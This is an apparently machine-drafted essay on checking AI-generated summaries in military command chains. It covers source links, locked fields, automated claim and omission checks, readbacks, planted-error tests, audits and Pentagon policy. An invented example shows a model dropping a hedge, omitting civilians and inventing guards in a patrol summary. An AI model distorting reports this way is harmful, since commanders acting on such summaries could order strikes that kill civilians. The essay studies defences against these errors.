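At Minab, commanders seem to have used the time saved to hit more targets. They could have chosen differently with the same software. But a headquarters under pressure will notice unused capacity before it notices unchecked reports, so the time will probably go to checking only if someone reserves it in advance. The Pentagon's public figures for GenAI.mil count users, prompts and hours saved, but don't show how people used those hours.

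## Checks that compare a message with its source

An officer with an hour set aside for checking still needs something to check a summary against. Some checks can be built into the message itself, and software can run others before anyone reads it. In this invented example, a patrol sends its company a four-line message.

| Line | Patrol's report |
|---|---|
| 1 | "14:20. Three men unloading crates at the pump house. We are 600 meters away." |
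| 2 | "Crates possibly ammunition. No markings seen." |
| 3 | "Woman and two children went inside at 14:05. Not seen since." |
| 4 | "Dust closed in at 14:40, so we pulled back." |

A model at company headquarters summarizes this message: "At 14:20, three men unloaded ammunition at the pump house. Two guards stood at the door." The summary drops "possibly", leaves out the woman and children, and adds two guards whom nobody saw. A commander who read only the summary might order an air strike.

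### Attaching the original and linking to it

The simplest check is to attach the patrol's four lines to every later version. Anyone who reads them can find all three errors. Originals take little data to send, since the 40,000 words that a brigade receives in a day take up about 240 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. The main limit is reading time, and a commander with time to read every original wouldn't need summaries. Secrecy is also an obstacle, since the text of an intercepted call can reveal how an agency obtained it.

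A source link reduces the reading needed to check a summary by taking the reader from each sentence to the source text that supports it. *LCDS* (2025) describes a system for hospital discharge summaries that gives every sentence in the patient's records an identifier. For each line of the summary, a model returns only the identifiers of the supporting sentences, and clicking the line highlights those sentences. Because the model doesn't copy out the sentences itself, it can't misquote them, though it can still choose the wrong ones.

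In the pump house summary, "ammunition" would link to line 2, where a reader would see "possibly". The mention of guards would have no link, or would link to a line that doesn't mention them. But no sentence in the summary would link to line 3, so a reader who followed every link might never learn about the children.

Short, exact passages seem to work best. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports a study of eight users, who rated passages from an ordinary retrieval system at 3.1 out of 5. One complained that the passages looked like search results. When passages were missing or inadequate, users often searched by keyword instead. A reader could check a mention of "ammunition" that way, but wouldn't think to search for children they didn't know about.

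Software also links summaries to their sources less reliably when the sources are untidy. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic links for intelligence analysts, using GPT-3.5. For summaries of news and social media posts about disasters, the linked passages fully supported 59% of the sentences, compared with at least 74% for news articles and reports on cyberattacks. Patrol reports are probably more like the disaster posts. The links were better when software first picked out whole sentences and the model only paraphrased them, and the summaries lost little or no content.

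### Fields a model may copy but not rewrite

A locked field is an entry that software copies from one version to the next without letting the model change it. Time, place, identity, number and confidence are good candidates because they are short and a small change to any of them can alter a decision. The patrol would enter "14:20", "pump house", "three men, unidentified" and "possibly ammunition" once, and the commander would see the same words.

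The level of certainty in a message needs this protection most. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three smaller models from 2025 summarize medical notes for the next clinician. When a finding stayed in the summary, the models kept its original level of certainty only 43–46% of the time. They turned about two in five findings into definite statements. Telling the models to preserve hedges raised the share of findings that kept their original certainty to 56–63%. The instruction helped, but a lock is still needed.

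One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly identified the level of certainty in a short passage 78% of the time when asked directly, and did worst on "possible". So it is safer for the patrol to fill in the confidence field than for a model to infer it from the text.

Locked fields would not catch the guards, who are mentioned in the free text. They would preserve the woman and children only if the form had a field for civilians. Every extra field takes a soldier time to fill in, and a badly designed field can force a guess, so each should accept "not known". A wrong entry will also reach the top of the chain unchanged, as the wrong names usually did in Zeng's relays.

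### Labeling AI use and starting from the original

A label showing which steps used AI helps readers see what to ask about, although it doesn't reveal any of the errors in the pump house summary. Readers of the Chinese ship report might have asked for the manifest sooner if they had known a chatbot had interpreted it. Air University's *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing* proposes a prominent notice on any document written with AI, a statement certifying that the generated information is accurate, and a citation for each generated passage.

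The citations would be more useful than the notice. If most reports carry the words "AI used", readers will learn as little from them as commanders learned from the warnings on old targets before the Minab strike. A note such as "AI summarized lines 1–4; Lt. Hale compared the result with the original" takes a few seconds longer to write, but it lets the next reader see what a person did. The certificate has the same weakness as any other sign-off. Labels also depend on honesty, and staff have a reason to omit them if they expect readers to distrust labeled reports.

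A different rule would stop errors from building up by requiring staff to make each summary from the original instead of the last summary. If every summary keeps 60% of the hedges it receives, three in a row keep:

0.6³ = 0.22

A brigade summary made directly from the patrol's report would keep 60%. It would still contain new errors, but it would not carry over the company's guards.

A model can easily do the extra reading, but the brigade loses the knowledge that officers add along the way, such as the intelligence officer's memory of two earlier bombs on the same road. Officers could add signed comments beside the original instead of rewriting it. If every headquarters uses the same model, though, their separate summaries may still contain the same mistake.

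### Checking each claim automatically

Software can compare a summary with its source before anyone reads it. It splits the summary into single claims and finds the source passage that best matches each one. A model then checks whether the passage supports the claim as worded. The software flags any claim that fails so that a person can review it.

| Claim in the summary | Best match in the report | Result |
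|---|---|---|
| Three men unloaded something at the pump house at 14:20. | Line 1 | Supported |
| They unloaded ammunition. | Line 2, "possibly ammunition" | Flagged |
| Two guards stood at the door. | None | Flagged |

Splitting the summary into claims helps because one wrong detail can be easy to miss when the rest is correct. The wording of the test also matters, since a checker that asks only whether the report mentions ammunition would pass the second claim. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes questions aimed at this problem, such as whether the summary presents a tentative claim as definite.

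The best checkers still make many mistakes. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a system that asks models from different companies questions about each claim and counts a contradiction only if two models agree on it. They used LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of 29,320 claims that people have labeled as supported or unsupported by a given document. On average across the benchmark's 11 datasets, the system accepted 82% of the supported claims and caught 77% of the unsupported ones.

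The average of those two rates, called balanced accuracy, was 79.5%, where random guessing would score 50%. That 79.5% was the highest score on the public leaderboard in mid-November 2026, but the runner-up was less than a tenth of a point behind. Progress seems slow, since *HalluGuard* (2025) listed 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, a year earlier.

Hobbs and Hinson own the company that sells GauntletScore, but they published the system's verdict on every claim so that others can recompute the score. On a sample of 2,992 claims, one of the system's three models scored 79.6% alone and the full system scored 80.0%, so a headquarters may not need a specialized product.

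The part of the benchmark closest to a staff summary pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences. There the system accepted 95% of the supported claims but caught only 33 of the 57 unsupported ones (58%). Its balanced accuracy was still the best on the leaderboard for this part. The errors that the system caught but one of its models missed were mostly details, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped, which would matter a great deal in a military report.

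Suppose an officer has 40 summaries containing 400 claims in total, of which 20 are unsupported. The table shows how a checker with these accuracy rates would perform.

| Rates used | Errors flagged | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 11 datasets | 15 | 5 | 69 |
| News articles and their summaries | 12 | 8 | 19 |

At a minute per flag, the officer would spend 84 minutes in the first case and 31 in the second, compared with 400 minutes to check every claim. This saves time only if nobody treats the unflagged claims as verified. False alarms waste time, and Hobbs and Hinson warn that they also teach people to ignore the checker.

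Stricter rules can make this worse. In the same test, a rule that compared numbers in the claim and the source caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones. In ordinary prose, the same number can appear as "12" or "a dozen", so exact comparison is safer in a locked field, where everyone has to write numbers the same way.

### Running the test backwards

None of these claim checks can detect that the woman and children were left out, because the summary contains no claim about them. To find omissions, software has to take each fact in the patrol's report and look for it in the summary. It would find that the summary also omits the 600 meters, the missing markings and the dust. A summary has to leave something out, so the software also needs to judge which omissions matter.

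Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained software to make this judgment using the records of 5,000 hospital stays. The software learned which sentences in the notes doctors tended to include in their own summaries. To check a model's summary of a new patient's notes, it picks the 100 sentences a doctor would be most likely to include. A language model then checks whether the summary covers them, and the software reports any that are missing.

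Two doctors reviewed 250 of the omissions it flagged in 25 summaries. At least one doctor considered 56% of them important, and both did for 28%. When a general model judged importance instead, the figures were 33% and 7%. The check took 18–20 seconds and cost 3–13 cents per summary. At a similar cost, a battalion could check 40 summaries for about $1 to $5.

The doctors did not read the complete records to look for other omissions, so nobody knows how many the software missed. The software would also probably not flag the lost "possibly", because it treats a sentence as covered if the summary reflects it even indirectly. An army that trained such software on old reports would teach it the old staffs' habits. If those staffs usually cut the distance and the light, the software would learn to treat them as unimportant.

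Checking for omissions is worth the effort. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patients' charts in which clinicians found 46 omissions but only five inventions. Other methods for finding omissions are still weak. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested whether a summary depends on a particular fact by changing the source text. Given one summary that included the fact and one that omitted it, the method could tell which was which only 59–62% of the time after allowing for harmless rewording, compared with 50% for guessing.

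The next table shows which checks could find the three errors in the pump house summary.

| Check | Lost "possibly" | Missing family | Invented guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached original | If someone reads it | If someone reads it | If someone reads it |
| Source links | If someone opens line 2 | No | If someone notices the missing or wrong link |
| Locked fields | If there is a confidence field | If there is a civilian field | No |
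| Automated claim check | Often | No | Often |
| Backward check | Probably not | Often | No |

A headquarters could cover all three by using a message form with fields for confidence and civilians, and an automated check that compares the message with its source in both directions. The fields are the most dependable part, but they protect only the information that someone thought to include on the form.

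### Whether links and labels make people more careful

Links help only if people open them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions while they could see an AI's answers. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 78% of responses agreed with it. Adding links reduced this to 68%. Links also raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 73%, so they didn't simply make people more suspicious.

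Links helped less when the wrong answer came with an explanation, which is closer to how a staff report reads. They reduced agreement with those answers from 83% to 77%. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Opening links was also associated with spending about twice as long on a question. Careful people may be more likely to open links, so the links may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

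The links in that experiment mostly led to accurate, relevant pages. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) also tested random citations, and people still trusted those answers more than answers with no citations. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Links can therefore make a bad report more convincing when readers don't open them.

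*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which confidence labels had small effects on how accurate people thought a chatbot's answers were. Each of the 5,151 participants saw one answer about gardening, math or medicine. On a five-point scale of accuracy, answers labeled high-confidence were rated 3.77 on average, and those labeled low-confidence 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers had the same two averages, so the label influenced people about as much as whether the answer was correct. That influence is useful if the label is right, but a wrong label could cancel out what readers notice for themselves.

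The participants in these experiments already knew that an AI had written the answers, so the experiments did not test labels that disclose AI use. The argument for such labels is that they help people trace errors, and we don't know whether they help people notice them.

*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that a citation gives users access to the source without showing which statements are likely to be wrong. A staff could have software flag doubtful claims and require the officer to open the source link for each one before approving the summary. An officer is more likely to open a few flagged links than every link in the summary.

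### What American intelligence rules already require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees American intelligence agencies, already requires several of these checks. Its directive ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers how analysts reason and express uncertainty, and ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers how they cite sources. The table draws on both directives.

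| Directive | Requirement | Similar check |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 206 | Add a numbered note wherever a judgment depends on a source. | Source link |
| ICD 206 | Where possible, cite the most original source in a usable form. | Working from the original |
| ICD 206 | Mark and explain any substantial change to an intelligence source's description of its own quality. | Locked field |
| ICD 203 | Use set terms for likelihood, such as "likely" for 55–80%. | Locked confidence field |
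| ICD 203 | Keep information from sources distinct from assumptions and judgments. | Separate fields for sightings and conclusions |

ICD 203 also separates likelihood from confidence. An analyst may think an attack is likely but have little confidence in that judgment because it rests on one informant. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them. Its likelihood terms sensibly leave out "possible", which readers can take to mean anything from 5% to 60%, though a corporal looking at a crate from 600 meters may have no better word.

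ODNI reapproved the analytic standards in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*. Federal News Network reported that ODNI set rules in December 2024 for citing public and commercial information, including AI-powered services. One reason was the growing usefulness of AI, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines*.

These rules leave out much of what a command chain sends. ICD 206 applies only to types of analysis that agencies designate, which would not normally include a patrol report or a platoon's orders. ICD 203 excludes purely law enforcement information. In a crisis or a fast-moving military operation, ICD 206 lets an agency send its analysis first and add the missing sources up to 30 days later. This delay is reasonable when lives depend on speed, but in the Chinese ship case the sources could have arrived weeks after the boarding party.

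It is unclear whether these rules covered the ship report. Even if they did, a correct note citing the manifest would only have shown readers where to look.

### When the source is wrong

Checks that compare a message with its source cannot detect errors in the source itself. Suppose the patrol at the pump house had misread its map and was actually watching a clinic. The locked field would carry "pump house" unchanged to the commander, the link would lead to line 1, and the claim checker would mark the location as supported. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes its test as whether evidence documents support a statement, which is different from whether the statement is true. At Minab, an accurate summary of the old database entry would still have described a school as part of a military base.

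Finding the patrol's mistake takes new information, such as a recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the town. Once someone has found it, source links can show which later messages relied on line 1. ODNI has a data format for machine-readable citations, designed partly to show agencies how often others use their reports. A brigade with similar records could find every summary and order that cites the patrol's report, even where a model had changed "pump house" to "water facility", and send each recipient a correction.

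## Checks by people before a decision is carried out

If a patrol misread its map and reported a clinic as a pump house, an officer at company headquarters might discover the mistake by radioing, "Is there any sign on the building?" Checks like this take time, often when people have the least to spare, so it matters how many errors each one catches. Armies publish few figures on this, but studies in aviation and hospitals have measured several of the same checks or similar ones.

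### Repeating a message back

Air traffic control depends on readbacks, in which pilots repeat the controller's instructions. If a controller clears a plane to 9,000 feet and the pilot answers "five thousand", the controller has a few seconds to notice the error.

Kim Cardosi's *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (1993) examined 48 hours of tapes from eight American control centers. Fewer than 1% of the 3,576 clearances led to a communication error, and errors became more common as controllers put more information into one message. Hospital laboratories have more to gain from readbacks, in which the listener repeats the message. For *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information* (2004), Barenfanger and colleagues had laboratory staff ask for a readback when they phoned in results. This exposed 29 errors in 822 calls,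 or about one in every 28.

A readback works only if the sender listens to it. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM crew in fog read back their route clearance and added that they were "now at takeoff". Those words revealed the misunderstanding, but the controller still thought they were waiting on the runway. The plane had begun its takeoff run, and it hit another airliner, killing 583 people.

Readback also can't correct a message that was wrong when it was sent. If an officer repeats "armed group of five" exactly, the sender learns only that the officer received the words correctly.

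### When a model writes the reply

Suppose a platoon leader has software that summarizes incoming orders and drafts the replies. The texts below are invented.

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Company's order | "Hold west of the bridge until the engineers report it clear." |
| Summary the platoon leader reads | "Cross the bridge once the engineers arrive." |
| Reply the software drafts | "Holding west of the bridge until the engineers report it clear." |

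The platoon leader glances at the reply and sends it. The company gets its own words back and confirms them, and the platoon drives onto the bridge when the engineers' truck pulls up. A readback is supposed to show that a person has understood the message, but this one shows only that the software received the text. Because the wording matches exactly, the company has no reason to ask again.

Aviation has a milder version of the problem. Controllers can send some clearances as text, and pilots accept them by pressing a button. This prevents mishearing, but the controller no longer learns how the pilots understood the message, so airlines commonly have both pilots read it separately before one of them answers.

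The platoon leader could likewise read the original order and repeat its main points aloud from memory. A model would be more useful at the company's end, where it could compare a transcript of his reply with the order and point out any differences.

### Briefing the plan back

American officers learn two fuller versions of this check. Subordinates give a confirmation brief right after receiving an order, telling the commander how they understand their task and its purpose. They give a backbrief once they have a plan, explaining how they intend to carry out the task.

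An infantry lieutenant could correctly read back "clear the culvert" while planning to chase off whoever was there. When he explained his plan, the commander would notice that it didn't include any engineers. The commander could also ask which instruction he would drop first if he ran short of time. If the lieutenant said he would delay the convoy to keep civilians 300 meters away, the commander would learn that he was about to defeat the purpose of the operation to maintain a distance nobody had chosen.

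The closest measurements come from hospital shift changes. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) covers nine hospitals that taught junior doctors to hand over patients in a fixed order. At the end of each handover, the receiving doctor summarized what they had heard and asked questions. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient. The hospitals introduced training and a new written form at the same time, so the receiver's summary may explain only part of the improvement.

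An army could test backbriefs by repeating Shattuck's experiment on commander's intent, but having only half of the company commanders brief their plans back before they faced the unexpected developments.

A backbrief that a model writes has the same weakness as a readback. A lieutenant can read out slides that he barely understands, so the commander should ask at least one question that the slides don't answer.

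### Asking the person who saw it

The officer should first ask the observer an open question, such as "What did you see?", because a question like "Was it a rifle?" suggests the answer. The officer then asks about the distance, the light and how long the observer watched, and after that what else the object could have been. The officer records the answers beside the report so that the next headquarters doesn't have to call the same patrol.

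In Uruzgan, the drone crew would have needed only seconds to ask the screeners how old the children were. Asking is harder when years have passed since the analysis, as they had at Minab. A target record that named the last analyst to study the site would have given a reviewer someone to phone, if that analyst was still on staff.

A call won't always work, because a patrol under fire can't answer and an observer may repeat an honest mistake. There are no good figures on how often such calls reveal an error. But *The Sunday Times* phoned the Dutch police and found problems in the Birmingham report that several layers of senior officers had missed.

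### A second analyst who starts from the raw material

A second analyst can work from the patrol reports, photographs or manifest without seeing the first analyst's conclusion. A third person then compares the two results and looks into any disagreement.

Breast screening uses the same method when two radiologists read each X-ray. In *Computer Aids and Human Second Reading as Interventions in Screening Mammography*, Taylor and Potts (2008) pooled the available studies and found that a second reader raised the cancer detection rate by about 10%. The gain was smaller than for independent pairs in Cymek's laboratory, perhaps because radiologists working alone already find most visible cancers.

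The second analyst needs evidence that could change the conclusion. In the Minab case, two analysts given the same 2013 photograph would both have seen a military base.

### Holding an action that can't be undone

A hold lets people prepare an action while a named officer checks the facts it depends on, but they can't carry it out until that officer agrees. For example, aircraft can take off and a boarding party can get ready during the check, but nobody can board or fire.

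Something like this saved the Chinese ship, though it is unclear whether a rule required officials to look at the report again or whether somebody became suspicious.

Some surgical checklists require the team to pause before the first incision and confirm the patient, the operation and the part of the body. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) reports that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals around the world introduced a checklist that included this pause. Ontario later told its hospitals to use such checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) reports that deaths at 101 of those hospitals went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance.

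Ontario's hospitals started with fewer deaths, so they had less room to improve. Some teams may also have ticked the boxes without stopping to check. An army can make this kind of box-ticking harder by asking for a fact, such as who last looked at a building and when, instead of asking whether the target has been verified, which anyone can answer with a yes.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

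A headquarters that wants to know its detection rate can plant errors where it knows the right answer:

1. An officer outside the review team changes one detail in each of 40 summaries, such as turning "possibly armed" into "armed", and keeps a list.
2. Reviewers receive these copies among their ordinary work.
3. After each review, software removes the planted error and keeps the reviewer's genuine corrections.
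4. Nobody can release the summary until the software has confirmed the removal.

If reviewers catch 26 of the 40 planted errors, their detection rate is 65%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 78%, so the headquarters couldn't tell whether a new model had made its reviewers slightly more careless. Planting 400 errors would narrow the interval to about 60–70%. The headquarters could spread them over a year and leave urgent messages out of the test.

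The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Reviewers may catch nearly every misspelled name but almost no missing hedges, and a single average detection rate would hide that difference.

Airports have done this for years, using software that adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. After the screener flags or misses the image, the software immediately displays a message that it was a test and records the result. Managers get a score for each screener.

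That score may be too high if test images appear much more often than real weapons. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reviewers who expect an error in every tenth summary will probably catch a larger share of errors than they would on an ordinary night. But planting errors regularly might also keep them more alert to the real ones.

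The tests should also continue after the first month. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results.

Testing one reviewer doesn't show how well the whole chain catches errors. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover government testers had carried mock weapons and explosives through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. A screener who spots every planted image can't stop an object that a colleague misses on a passenger's body. An army could test a whole command chain during an exercise by planting errors in the first reports.

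### Auditing messages after release

Planting errors in messages tests how well people review them. To estimate how many errors got past reviewers, auditors compare a random sample of released messages with their sources.

Suppose they check 300 and find no distortion. If 1% of all messages were distorted, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be:

0.99^300 = 0.05

If auditors check a random sample of 300 messages and find no distortions, they can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of distortion is below about 1%. They can estimate this limit by dividing three by the number of messages checked. At six minutes per message, the audit takes 30 hours. If the auditors overlook a fifth of distortions, the limit rises to about 1.25%.

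The two tests are more informative together. If an audit finds errors in 2% of released messages and reviewers catch 65% of planted errors, the drafts must have had an error rate of roughly:

0.02 / 0.35 = 5.7%

The calculation assumes that each faulty draft has one error and that the real errors are as hard to spot as the planted ones. It helps a headquarters decide whether to look for a better model or give its reviewers more time.

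Levinson (2025), a Space Force officer who previously ran AI companies, proposes in *How to Keep Generative AI from Crashing in Combat* that each team appoint one subject expert to oversee quality. This person would retest the model on the same 20–50 examples whenever the model or its instructions change, and would approve everything the team uses in a briefing.

A team could start this next week with a spreadsheet and would probably notice if an update made the model much worse. But by the rule of three, even 50 results without an error are compatible with an error rate of 6%. The plan also makes one person responsible for reading everything, and Levinson gives no results from a unit that has tried it.

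In an article for the Modern War Institute, the captains who drafted orders with AI at Fort Polk prefer named validators for each type of document. An artillery officer could check fire plans, for example, and an intelligence officer could check enemy sightings. The captains also want version control and one master copy. They argue that a brigade without these measures would be better off without AI, which is a strong claim given that they had no second brigade for comparison.

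### Matching checks to distortions

The next table includes the software checks as well, because they usually come first and take the least of anyone's time.

| Distortion | Earliest check likely to catch it | Next chance |
|---|---|---|
| Changed time, place or number | Locked field | Readback |
| Lost hedge | Locked confidence field | Question to the observer |
| Overgeneralization | Automated claim check | Second analyst |
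| Invented detail | Automated claim check | Reviewer who opens the original |
| Important omission | Backward check | Second analyst |
| One source that looks like two | Source links | Question to the observer |
| Order taken in the wrong sense | Confirmation brief | Backbrief |
| Instruction that nobody decided | Backbrief | Question to the commander |
| Observer's mistake | Question to the observer | New photograph during a hold |
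| Outdated record | Software that flags old dates | Second analyst with new images |

Readback catches a changed number only if the change happened between the two people talking. The table also has no row for a fact that nobody put into a message, such as the presence of the Black Hawks over Iraq. To find such a fact, someone has to ask every unit that might know, "Do you have anyone in this area?"

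### Where to spend an hour of a reviewer's time

A reviewer with one hour could spend six minutes checking each of ten supply reports or the whole hour studying one request for an air strike. Suppose one supply report in 20 contains an error and a six-minute check reveals it 60% of the time. The reviewer would find an average of 0.3 errors in the ten reports. If the strike request has a 2% chance of containing a serious error and an hour's study would reveal it half the time, the reviewer would find an average of 0.01 serious errors.

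The supply reports yield 30 times as many errors, but bombing a school is far more than 30 times as bad as sending too little fuel. A headquarters that judged its reviewers by the number of errors they found would wrongly push them to focus on the supply reports.

Reviewers should start with messages that could lead to irreversible actions, especially those that rely on one source or that software has flagged. They should also spend a little time checking messages picked at random, so that they notice if supply reports, for example, get much worse.

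### When waiting costs lives

Checks take time, and an enemy may act before they are finished. Perry (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that many commanders prefer an "80 percent" solution now to a perfect one that comes too late, but he adds that making a flawed decision quickly does not fix it.

Two incidents in the Persian Gulf show the dangers of waiting too long and of firing too soon. In 1987, the crew of the American frigate *Stark* tracked an approaching Iraqi jet without firing on it, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. Fourteen months later, the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recounts that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Waiting longer before firing might have saved the airliner, but it would not have helped the *Stark*.

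Suppose an army holds each of 100 planned strikes for ten minutes so that people can check the report behind it. If ten of the strikes rest on wrong reports and the check catches half of those, the hold prevents five wrong strikes. If a wrong strike and an escaped target lead to about the same number of deaths, the hold is worthwhile as long as it lets fewer than five of the 90 genuine targets escape. It is therefore easier to justify for buildings than for missile launchers, which may well drive off in ten minutes.

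The length of the hold should depend on how soon the target could move or attack. In Uruzgan, the convoy was hours away from the soldiers it supposedly threatened. On the *Gettysburg*, the crew had about a minute between missiles, so any useful check had to happen before the jets came back. A commander may need to waive a hold in an emergency, but writing down the reason would let others see later whether waivers had become routine.

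Extra checkers can grow careless because they rely on one another, which is a reason to give each person a different source to look at and to tell them that some of the errors are planted.

### What the rules require in late 2026

Pentagon policy is clearer about who is responsible than about what they must do. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reports that, according to an official, the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully. Lyngaas also reports that a 2023 directive is still in effect. It requires weapon systems to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. The directive concerns weapons, so it offers little guidance to an analyst who pastes a cargo manifest into a chatbot.

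The U.S. Marine Corps' *ENTERPRISE GENERATIVE ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE AVAILABILITY AND GOVERNANCE* requires everyone to verify what GenAI.mil produces before using it officially, and holds users accountable for the result. In 2024, the Army encouraged its commands to develop their own ways of weighing the risks and benefits of generative AI tools instead of banning them, according to Executive Gov (2024). Local rules can be useful because a hospital and an artillery unit need different checks, but a brigade that receives a report from another service can't tell what "verified" meant there. Schuler relays that CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information across the military and intelligence agencies.

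Training is also at an early stage. In *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*, Graham (2026) reports that a defense intelligence training board is still working on requirements that an official called "very basic". In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) ask whether the Pentagon can evaluate AI systems before it deploys them.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to the Maven software since the Minab strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command has added more public information about civilian activity and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

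These changes address what reportedly went wrong at Minab, and software can compare dates and images across thousands of sites faster than people can. But Maven can't correct the military's main intelligence databases. If an analyst rejects a target because it is a school and nobody updates the record, the same error can reappear on the next list. The Pentagon hasn't published its Minab inquiry, so outsiders can't check whether the changes address the actual causes.

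People also need time to act on the flags. Lyngaas quotes Gen. Michael Kurilla, the former head of Central Command, as saying its system could handle more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. With ten reviewers on duty around the clock, each target would get about 14 minutes. At the 5,000 targets a day that Kane and Chaudhry attribute to Project Maven, each would get less than three minutes. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the administration ended the military's civilian-harm program in 2025 and lowered the level of authorization needed for lethal force.

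Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies existing tasks, and he thinks the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He also said militaries rarely ask for tools that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

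West Midlands Police took a simpler step and suspended its use of Copilot. That removes one source of invented football matches on the force's own computers, but it would not stop an officer from misremembering an unrecorded video call. If the force had also required someone to read the claims about Amsterdam back to the Dutch commanders before each meeting, one phone call could have exposed most of the errors, whether a person or a chatbot had introduced them.
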